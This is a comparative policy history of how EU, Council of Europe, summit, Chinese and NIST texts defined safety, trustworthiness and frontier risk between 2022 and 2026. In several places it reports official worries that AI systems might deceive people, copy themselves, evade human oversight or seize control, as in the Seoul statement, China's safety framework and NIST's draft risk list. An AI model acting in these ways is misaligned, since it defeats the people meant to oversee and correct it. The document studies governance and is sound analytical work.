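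The Act did not specify how much compute makes a model "general-purpose". When the Commission consulted on guidelines in April 2025, it proposed 10^22 operations. The final guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, raised the figure to 10^23 and required that the model be able to generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission derived the higher figure from the compute that developers typically need to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that a recital of the Act associates with generality. The tenfold increase removed many smaller models from the law's basic duties. Both figures are indicative, so a model above the threshold that does one narrow job, such as playing chess, is not general-purpose. The threshold for systemic risk stayed at 10^25.

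### Lobbying over general models

OpenAI's lobbying is the best documented. In September 2022, the company sent a paper to Commission and Council officials. *Time* obtained it through a freedom of information request, and Billy Perrigo reported on it in the magazine in June 2023. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves, and wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself". It also argued that labelling AI-generated content that could pass for human work would be enough, and that such content should not be treated as high-risk.

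Parliament's text gave OpenAI both things it had asked for. A recital states that the new duties for foundation models "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems", and the text requires generative models to disclose that their output is machine-generated. OpenAI's paper is good evidence of what the company wanted, because OpenAI wrote it at the time and not for publication. It is only moderate evidence of influence, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar things and nothing shows that members of Parliament, rather than the officials who received it, worked from the paper. Parliament also added a dozen lines of duties for foundation models, which OpenAI had not requested.

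The Future of Life Institute, which had less success with NIST, wanted the Act to impose duties on the developers of general systems, not just on the companies that build on them. In 2022 several people connected with the institute, among them Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, proposed that the Act define general-purpose AI systems to include those that can do tasks for which they were "not intentionally and specifically trained". Parliament's definition covers a system adaptable to applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed", and the similar wording suggests that Parliament drew on the proposal. The phrase did not reach the final law, which defines general-purpose AI models by their generality and competence.

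The institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, also had an effect that members of Parliament acknowledged. In April, a dozen members working on the Act replied publicly. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules tailored to powerful general-purpose AI. Parliament adopted some such rules in June. The members were already discussing the subject, so the letter probably strengthened an existing plan.

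Civil-society groups cared more about other parts of the Act. In November 2021, more than 100 organisations, including the digital-rights network EDRi, called for wider bans, assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, and rights for people whom AI systems affect. Parliament then defined an "affected person", required such assessments from those who deploy high-risk systems, and proposed bans on predictive policing and on inferring emotions in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. In April 2023, in a statement coordinated by the AI Now Institute in New York, more than 50 experts warned that developers of general models should not escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. They were objecting to the exemption in the Council's text for providers who rule out high-risk uses. Parliament's article on foundation models had no such exemption, and neither does the final law.

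The last big push came from governments. In November 2023, weeks before the deal, Reuters reported on a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, arguing that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the French and German national champions, had been making much the same argument. The three countries could have come close to blocking the law in the Council.

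The three governments got part of what they wanted. Most models face light duties, and providers of the strongest models can use a code of practice to show that they comply. But the duties for models with systemic risk are binding, and the Commission can fine companies that breach them. The paper shows what the three governments wanted, and the timing makes it likely that they influenced the compromise. But negotiators had been discussing tiers since October, and without records of the closed meetings, outsiders cannot tell whether the two-tier system was a concession to the three governments or would have emerged anyway.

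### Control and alignment with human intent

Parliament's June 2023 recitals on foundation models do not mention alignment with human intent. The closest phrases concern "sufficient technical understanding and control over the model" and uncertainty over how such models will evolve "in terms of self-governance", an unclear phrase that probably refers to companies.

The final law does mention alignment, in Recital 110. The copy of the Act that the Future of Life Institute publishes online lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital also lists lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models "making copies of themselves" or training other models, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city.

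The recital copies the phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" word for word from the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. The items on weapons, self-replication and chain reactions come, with light editing, from the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published two days earlier. The G7's list expands one that American AI companies had agreed with the White House in July. The wording therefore entered the Act after the summit and no later than 2 February 2024, when the member governments' ambassadors approved the text.

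This is the clearest textual match in the history of the Act. Negotiators added the sentence on frontier risk after Parliament's public debate had ended. No consultation covered it, and they took it from documents that were also drafted in private. In effect, the companies that helped write the White House list in July supplied part of the EU's description of systemic risk before most Europeans had seen the phrase.

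The recital's legal weight is modest. The drafters attribute the risks to "international approaches" and do not themselves state that AI may escape control. The binding definition of systemic risk mentions neither control nor alignment. But a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and regulators and courts can use the recital to decide what that includes. The word "unintended" leaves a gap, because a developer might deliberately give a system more freedom than anyone can supervise. The drafters partly cover this earlier in the recital by listing a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that influence the risk. They do not mention deception by the system.

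### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed its "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

None of the three terms changed. The amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, add two categories of smaller company to the Act's list of definitions and revise one existing term, "safety component". AI that serves as a safety component of certain products can count as high-risk. Under the new wording, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify, unless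 its failure would endanger health and safety.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* justifies the change on the grounds that the old definition was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Lawmakers also specify there that the provider determines the intended purpose, which gives providers another judgment to make when Laux and colleagues thought they already had too many. The exception for dangerous failures limits the damage. The change may not have come from the Commission, because the matching recital in a draft published by the Council of the EU is numbered 4a, and drafters use such numbers for paragraphs they insert into an existing text.

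The omnibus also weakened a duty that Parliament had introduced in 2023 alongside its general principles. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy." Now they have to support its development but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The omnibus postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, which matters more for the definition of "trustworthy" because only those requirements turned the HLEG's list into binding duties for particular uses. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They also extended the Act's bans to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

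## 2022–2026: the Council of Europe treaty and the AI summit declarations

While the EU was finishing its AI Act, many of the same governments were negotiating an AI treaty through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The Council set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2022 to write the treaty, and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined as observers. Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, on 17 May 2024. In the same years, governments signed much shorter, non-binding declarations at a series of AI summits.

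### From "safety" to "reliability"

The civil liberties group Statewatch put the committee's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), online although the committee had marked it "restricted". Three more drafts followed in 2023: the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in January, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in July and the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in December. The table shows the safety provision from the first draft to the treaty.

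| Version | Heading | What states must do | Qualities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None (one of ten clauses) | "ensure" adequate requirements | Safety, security, robustness, cybersecurity and three concerning data |
| January 2023 | Principle of Safety | The same | The same seven |
| July 2023 | Safety, security and robustness | "take appropriate measures to ensure" them | The same, plus performance |
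| December 2023 | Reliability and trust | Undecided between "promote" and "ensure" | Eleven, including safety |
| May 2024 | Reliability | "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" reliability | Quality and security, as optional examples |

The only recorded reason for the change is editorial. The Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023) reports that delegates in December asked whether the "long list of technical terms" was future-proof and "not too granular". The Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024) records a January proposal to shorten the heading and move "trust" and "trustworthiness" to the preamble and the explanatory report. By March, the list had also been removed, along with "safety". The minutes do not identify who wanted either change.

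It was reasonable to shorten a list of eleven overlapping qualities, and UNESCO's member states had cut lists for similar reasons in 2021. But an editor who only wanted a shorter article could have kept "safety" and dropped "data integrity". Reliability and safety also mean different things. A chatbot that gives correct instructions for making a toxin every time someone asks is reliable but not safe. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty partly makes up for the omission, since it lists safety among the key aspects of reliability and calls for developers to treat it as a core requirement, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

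The article on "safe innovation" began in the 2022 draft as a separate clause on supervised environments for testing AI, often called regulatory sandboxes, and did not replace the safety article. It had its present title by January 2023. Its purpose is to help developers. It also became weaker. Under the July 2023 text, each state "shall provide for" such environments, while under the treaty each state "is called upon to enable" them "as appropriate". Some delegates wanted to call it "responsible" or "human-centric" innovation, which would have removed the last use of "safe" from the treaty's principles.

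The final preamble includes the word "trustworthiness". The 2023 drafts had offered three endings for the passage, one of which listed human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and privacy and data governance, all headings from the HLEG's guidelines. In the final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), governments commit simply to "fostering trustworthiness of artificial intelligence systems". The explanatory report adds that trustworthy systems embody principles such as the treaty's own. The equally official French version uses *fiabilité* for both "trustworthiness" in the preamble and "reliability" in the article, so French readers cannot see the distinction that delegates had discussed in January.

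### A duty to switch off

The December 2023 minutes also record a proposal that the article on democratic institutions include a legal obligation to terminate AI systems "if human control was no longer possible". Neither the draft published ten days later nor the treaty includes this obligation. In December and January, delegates suggested that the definition of an AI system should reflect the risk of diminished human control, but the committee adopted the OECD's 2023 definition.

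The minutes do not name the proposal's sponsor, but its wording matches the Universal Guidelines for AI, which a civil-society coalition published in 2018. The guidelines end with a duty to terminate a system if human control of it "is no longer possible". Marc Rotenberg, who led that work, later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington group that took part in the treaty talks as an observer. The match is good evidence that the idea came from the guidelines, but weaker evidence that CAIDP proposed it, since any delegate could have borrowed the published text.

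Delegates discussed the proposal together with red lines (bans on certain uses of AI), which had been getting weaker since the start. The 2022 draft banned social scoring and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions. The January 2023 draft had no article on prohibited practices. The July 2023 draft required states to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban. The treaty requires them only to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses that they themselves consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

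The treaty also exempts national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build a stronger one would therefore mostly fall outside the treaty, as it would fall outside the AI Act.

### Who the treaty binds

The drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 applied to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", and the July 2023 draft did not distinguish between the two. But Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described an American-led push in June 2023 to exclude private companies.

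The December draft offered three options for the treaty's scope. The first covered both public authorities and private companies. The second applied to public authorities and asked states to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. The third covered both but let states deal with the private sector "progressively". According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the January meeting ended in stalemate, with the US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatening not to sign a treaty that bound companies. The official minutes of that meeting mention only "the need for a comprehensive scope".

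*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the bargaining from interviews. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. The US wanted companies excluded by default, with a right to opt in, because Congress had passed no general AI law and President Biden's executive order mostly reached federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the US. The press reports, the law firm and the interviews all identify the US as the leader of this group, and it had a legal reason for its position, so the attribution is solid even without minutes that name the speakers.

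The final text is closest to the December draft's second option. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether they will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by "other appropriate measures". The Commission won the declaration requirement, but the explanatory report allows the other measures to be voluntary, so a government could rely on its companies' promises.

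American officials, this time the side seeking broader coverage, wanted the treaty to include national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records would find it hard to join. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments were insisting on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The treaty therefore exempts national security, on the understanding that states still respect international law.

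### Objections and signatures

About 68 civil-society and industry representatives took part as observers, but they could not join the drafting group. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process to draft EU*, citing Euractiv, attributed the exclusion to a US proposal. CAIDP's *Statement on AI Committee draft recommendation for Council of Europe AI Treaty* blamed it on non-member states and called the procedure secretive. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group was faster and that governments' positions had been leaking. Observers received drafts but had little time to comment.

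Civil-society groups argued in a statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) that the treaty should respect existing rights and "not reformulate them as mere principles". Others wanted the same rules for companies and governments, and no blanket exemption for security. At the last meeting, in March 2024, the network of national human rights institutions objected to the treaty's content and to how the committee had examined it. CAIDP joined the statement, and Equinet (2024), which represents 48 national equality bodies, joined part of it. The committee "took note" of the statement, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024).

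The chair's first draft, in June 2022, already required assessments of the impact on human rights and had an appendix for the method. Hoxtell counts this requirement among civil society's successes, but that looks doubtful, because campaigners may have protected it but did not add it during these negotiations.

Supporters of the weaker text argued that more countries would sign it. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members preferred broad participation to ambitious wording, and they gave up little because the AI Act would bind them anyway. As they had argued, the weaker text drew more signatures, including those of all five countries that had reportedly threatened to stay out. The US, the UK and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed within about a year. But the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members,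 to enter into force, and the Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order that had shaped the American position.

### Summit vocabulary

Governments held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

| Text | Signatories | "Frontier AI" | Extreme harm | "Safe" and "trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Defined | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" |
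| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Used | Not described | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Used | "severe risks" | The same phrase |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Absent | Absent | Two items in a list of seven adjectives |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Absent | Absent | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |

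At Bletchley, governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrow ones, that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. They named misuse and problems of control as sources of risk and warned of possible "catastrophic" harm. Six months later, the ministers in Seoul dropped that word but described the dangers more specifically. They wrote that models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or might themselves evade human oversight through manipulation, deception or self-replication. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement.

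The ministers also aimed to propose shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

The French hosts' statement in Paris did not include the shared thresholds. It focused on access, sustainability and jobs, and its passage on safety mainly commended the earlier summits. The UK refused to sign, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Three days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change consistent with its concern about national security. The US also refused, without a formal explanation at the time. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance objected to the whole emphasis on risk, saying that he had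 come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later, although Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The summit had a working group called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The British government had also recently come to prefer "security", but only the timing connects the two changes.

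The summit hosts did not publish successive drafts, so outsiders can compare only the finished declarations, each of which had a different host and different signatories. The Paris declaration may have dropped "frontier AI" because France had other priorities, because 30 more signatories had to agree, or because one government objected. The treaty's minutes, by contrast, list the proposals that failed. The most reliable evidence of the summits' influence is in later texts, such as the AI Act recital that contains a sentence from the Bletchley Declaration.

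### The UN's definition

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appeared in US policy before it entered international texts. The White House used it for the promises it obtained from AI companies in July 2023 and in the title of Biden's executive order that October. The US then sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which member states adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024.

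Unlike the OECD's principles or the AI Act, the resolution defines the term it uses, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The definition covers only systems "in the non-military domain", from before the design stage to decommissioning. Such systems are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respect human rights and international law, preserve privacy, serve sustainable development and are responsible. Nothing in the definition requires a system to avoid causing harm or to resist attack. The closest criterion is "reliable", as in the Council of Europe's treaty. The definition also includes no frontier-risk concept, and it leaves out autonomous weapons because it covers only non-military AI.

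### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, although ministers in Seoul had hoped two and a half years earlier to propose such limits. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Council of Europe's negotiators had accepted a weaker text to gain signatures, but the Paris Call, also weak, attracted only six governments.

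## 2023–2026: China's generative AI rules and safety framework

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), released draft rules on generative AI for public comment on 11 April 2023, two months before the European Parliament adopted its position on foundation models. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final version, called "interim measures", in July. The measures are binding and mostly concern what chatbots and image generators produce for the public. A standards committee under the CAC first published the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it each September since. The framework also covers loss of control and weapons, which the measures do not mention.

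### From draft to interim measures

The table compares the main provisions of the draft and the final text in English translation. The draft translation is *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The final text translation is *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

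| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing and using generative AI products, and serving the public | Art. 2: serving the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: content "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4: "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Art. 7: providers must "be able to ensure" that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: "effective measures" to increase the same qualities |
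| Copyright in training data | Art. 7: no infringing content in the data | Art. 7: no infringement of others' rights |
| Unlawful output | Art. 15: retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Art. 14: stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Art. 6: before any service to the public | Art. 17: only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
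| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | Art. 21: no fine of its own |

Providers could not have met the April draft's accuracy requirement, because language models produce some false text however carefully they are trained. A chatbot that gave the wrong year for a battle would have put its provider in breach. The July version requires providers to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it. The effort required can vary with the type of service, so a medical assistant may need more checking than a tool for writing stories.

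The drafters did not relax the political duties in the same way. The July list of banned content adds harm to national security and the nation's image, but drops a catch-all about upsetting economic or social order. It still bans false information, but as "fake and harmful information", which probably exempts harmless mistakes.

The narrower scope may be partly a clarification. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft covers research, development and use in their own right. The Chinese sentence is looser and could cover development and use only where they lead to a public service. The July text settles this by exempting companies, universities and research institutes that have not offered a service to the public in mainland China. Like the EU AI Act, it therefore leaves a gap for unreleased models.

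For training data, the drafters again required companies to make an effort rather than give a guarantee, which is more realistic for a data set of billions of web pages. The copyright rule changed more subtly. A single pirated article in the data would have broken the April rule, but under the July rule a company can argue that training on the article does not infringe anyone's rights. The rule on personal information, which requires consent or another lawful basis, hardly changed.

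Some of the detail later returned at a lower legal level, in a national standard. According to the translators' note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the final standard contains much more than its draft about keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. The translators doubt that anyone can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies are competing to release models.

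The draft also required providers to give regulators, on request, information that could affect users' "trust or choices", such as descriptions of the training data. In July, the drafters replaced this with a duty to explain training data and algorithms to inspectors, and removed the reference to users' trust.

### Comments and official reasons

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) invited public comment on its *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) until 10 May, through channels that included a Ministry of Justice website. The CAC did not publish the responses, so Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, inferred their likely content from public statements by industry participants and legal experts. Nobody outside the government can therefore check whether the drafters adopted a commenter's wording,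 as is possible with NIST.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) records that the regulator's leadership approved the measures on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. Staff may have begun revising before the deadline, or the other six bodies may have changed the text before its publication in July. Without the May version, outsiders cannot tell which edits answered comments and which ones ministries wanted.

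Lawyers who followed the process disagree somewhat about why the final duties were more restrained than the draft's. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), writing for the law firm Han Kun in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), say the final text widely absorbed public feedback and credit the comments with the exemption for research and internal use. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, notes that the firm had published its own suggestions on the draft. The firm therefore knew the arguments well, but also had a reason to believe that suggestions like its own had worked. Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a similar comparison from the firm Zhong Lun, also finds the final duties more restrained, but attributes this to the state's support for AI development.

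The official explanation supports Cai. In a question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials say the measures are meant to carry out instructions from Xi Jinping and the party leadership, promote the healthy development of generative AI, and implement existing laws. They cite a meeting of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, at which Xi called for attention to developing general AI, building an environment for innovation, and preventing risks, but they do not mention the public comments.

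That Politburo meeting took place on 28 April 2023, in the middle of the comment period. Companies and lawyers were asking for lighter rules while the party leadership was asking officials to help the industry grow. Either the comments or the Politburo's position could explain the changes, but the CAC had much more reason to follow the Politburo.

Other government bodies may also have influenced the final text. The CAC drafted the April version, but the planning commission, the ministries responsible for industry, science, education and policing, and the broadcasting regulator joined it in issuing the final version in July. That version added provisions on sharing computing resources and opening up public data for training, which fit the work of the planning and industry officials. No public record shows who wrote them.

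### What *anquan* and *kexin* cover

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The official English title of the 2024 framework uses "safety", while China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese political language, translates the same word as "security". CSET's translators use both. The framework covers data leaks, political content and foreign export restrictions as well as accidents and misaligned systems. One paragraph on AI-generated content lists threats to citizens' lives and property, to national security and to "ideological security".

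*Kexin* (可信) means "worthy of trust", and its use has shifted. In the 2023 draft, it appears in the phrase *anquan kexin*, which describes the software, computing power and data that the state encourages companies to use. The interim measures, issued that July, add chips to the list. DigiChina translates the phrase as "secure and reliable" and AGORA as "safe and reliable", and neither uses "trustworthy". The phrase appears alongside support for China's own innovation, so it concerns dependable suppliers more than how an AI system behaves.

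Chinese policy researchers had applied *kexin* ("trustworthy") to AI itself well before it became an official heading in the safety framework in 2025. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021, and its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) builds on that paper.

### Three versions of the safety framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, is responsible for the framework. The table shows the framework's structure in each of its three versions.

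| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Inherent to the technology; from its application | Adds wider effects on society and resources | The same three |
| Principles | Four | Adds "trustworthy application" and preventing loss of control | The same five |
| Trustworthy AI | One mention, under research on explainability | Appendix of fundamental principles | Appendix kept |
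| Grading of risks | Proposed in general terms | Five levels, from low to extremely serious | Appendix on grading |
| AI agents | No separate guidance | No separate appendix | Appendix on managing their risks |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered weapons and loss of control. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it told developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts the misuse of AI for weapons among the areas where version 2.0 broke new ground, but version 2.0 was expanding on a risk that version 1.0 had already identified.

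Version 2.0 explained how the danger arises. According to passages quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), broad training data may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some systems add retrieval tools, which look up documents while answering. Extremists could combine the two. The main remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote is still to exclude sensitive training data, with the same wording as in 2024. Excluding that data does little about retrieval, which can supply documents that were never in the training set.

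The 2024 framework addressed loss of control briefly but directly. The last of its "ethical risks" was that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Several of these dangers also appear in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China had not signed. The framework's only technical measure for this risk was emergency controls for AI in sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and these would do nothing about a system that escaped from a research laboratory.

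In 2025, the drafters kept the whole list and added that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what anyone expected. Jiang's translation says that such developments "cannot be excluded", and China Media Project's translation of the 2024 passage has nearly the same qualification. The Chinese drafters kept self-awareness in their list, whereas the HLEG had cut artificial consciousness back to a footnote.

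Version 2.0 improved the remedies more than the description. It recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Its appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, so that people keep the final decision, and also calls for value alignment, which the best-known Western lists leave out. The values include official ones as well as users' own. Version 1.0 called for developers to align AI with official principles such as a "people-centered approach", and the binding measures require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values".

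Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") for AI. In general use, the word can mean that something no longer follows rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. Version 1.0 of the safety framework uses the English phrase for an ordinary failure caused by improper use or an attack, and version 2.0 also applies it to weapons knowledge that spreads beyond anyone's control.

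The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a self-accelerating trend, already under way, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can predict and control. The framework's other new emphasis is on agents, as AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

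### Competing explanations

Expert influence may be one reason the framework pays growing attention to extreme risk. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgments of version 2.0 list leading research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory praised the new focus on human control in a commentary on the CAC's website, and Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the document had brought existential risks into policy. Both wrote about the finished text, so their commentaries show that the regulator welcomed these ideas, but they do not show who proposed them.

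Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical, arguing that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Both views could be true if the experts officials invite to draft have influence and those who only publish opinions do not. The CAC guided the second and third versions of the framework, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that worked on the third, a cyberspace research institute and the CAC's data and technology centre. Neither account mentions an open call for comments.

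Industrial policy best explains the 2023 revisions, because they helped companies, and officials cited development as a reason for them. It also clearly influenced version 1.0 of the framework, which gives priority to innovation and lists foreign export restrictions as a risk to the AI supply chain. But industrial policy alone doesn't explain why the framework warns about machines seizing power.

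Hong offers a third explanation, that China was aligning with international norms and responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". The official English translations of each version are consistent with this, as is China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The drafters may well have borrowed the term in the appendix's title from abroad, though they could also have found it in the Chinese white paper of 2021.

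Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. The regulator released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. The 2024 version had already led to new Chinese standards, and ten days after the 2025 release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

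## 2024–2025: US guidance on generative AI and on misuse

NIST wrote several documents in response to President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. One of them included a list of generative AI's risks, from which NIST removed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour in July 2024. Two months later, China's standards committee published a framework that warned of AI seizing control from humans.

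The order gave NIST 270 days to produce, among other things, a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework and guidelines for testing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large, general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

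The companion became the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The US AI Safety Institute, a unit that NIST set up after the order, wrote separate guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1).

### The twelve risks in the Profile

To write the Profile, NIST combined the work of a public working group with replies to a request for information (NIST, 2023). It published a draft on 29 April 2024 and asked for comments on it and three other drafts by 2 June. The final version came out on 26 July, the order's deadline. The draft and the final version share the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (both NIST, 2024), and both list twelve risks, in a slightly different order.

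| Risk (new name in July, if changed) | Definition, April 2024 | Definition, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information (CBRN Information or Capabilities) | Easier access to "materially nefarious information" on such weapons or dangerous biological materials | Adds "design capabilities" and covers any dangerous material or agent |
| Confabulation | False content that a system states confidently | Adds that it may mislead or deceive users |
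| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations (Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content) | Easier access to violent or radicalising content and to advice on self-harm or crime | Adds hateful and stereotyping content |
| Data Privacy | Leaks, disclosure or de-anonymisation of personal data | Adds unauthorised use |
| Environmental (Environmental Impacts) | Effects of the resources used in training | Adds the resources used in operation |
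| Human-AI Configuration | Aversion to AI, over-reliance, treating it as human, emotional entanglement, misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour by the system, misuse by people | Only the first four, with automation bias |
| Information Integrity | Easier spread of unvetted or misleading content | Nearly the same |
| Information Security | Easier cyberattacks, and more ways to attack AI itself | Adds loss of a system's availability |
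| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying, exposure of trade secrets, plagiarism | Adds a caveat about fair use |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Easier production of abusive imagery | Nearly the same |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization (Harmful Bias or Homogenization) | Toxic content, worse results for some groups or languages, uniform output | Moves toxic content to another heading, adds discrimination |
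| Value Chain and Component Integration | Untraceable parts from suppliers, poor vetting | Nearly the same |

Most of these edits are minor changes to grouping and wording. Hate speech was grouped with violent content, and "bias" became "harmful bias", as it had in version 1.0 of NIST's framework and in the OECD's principles.

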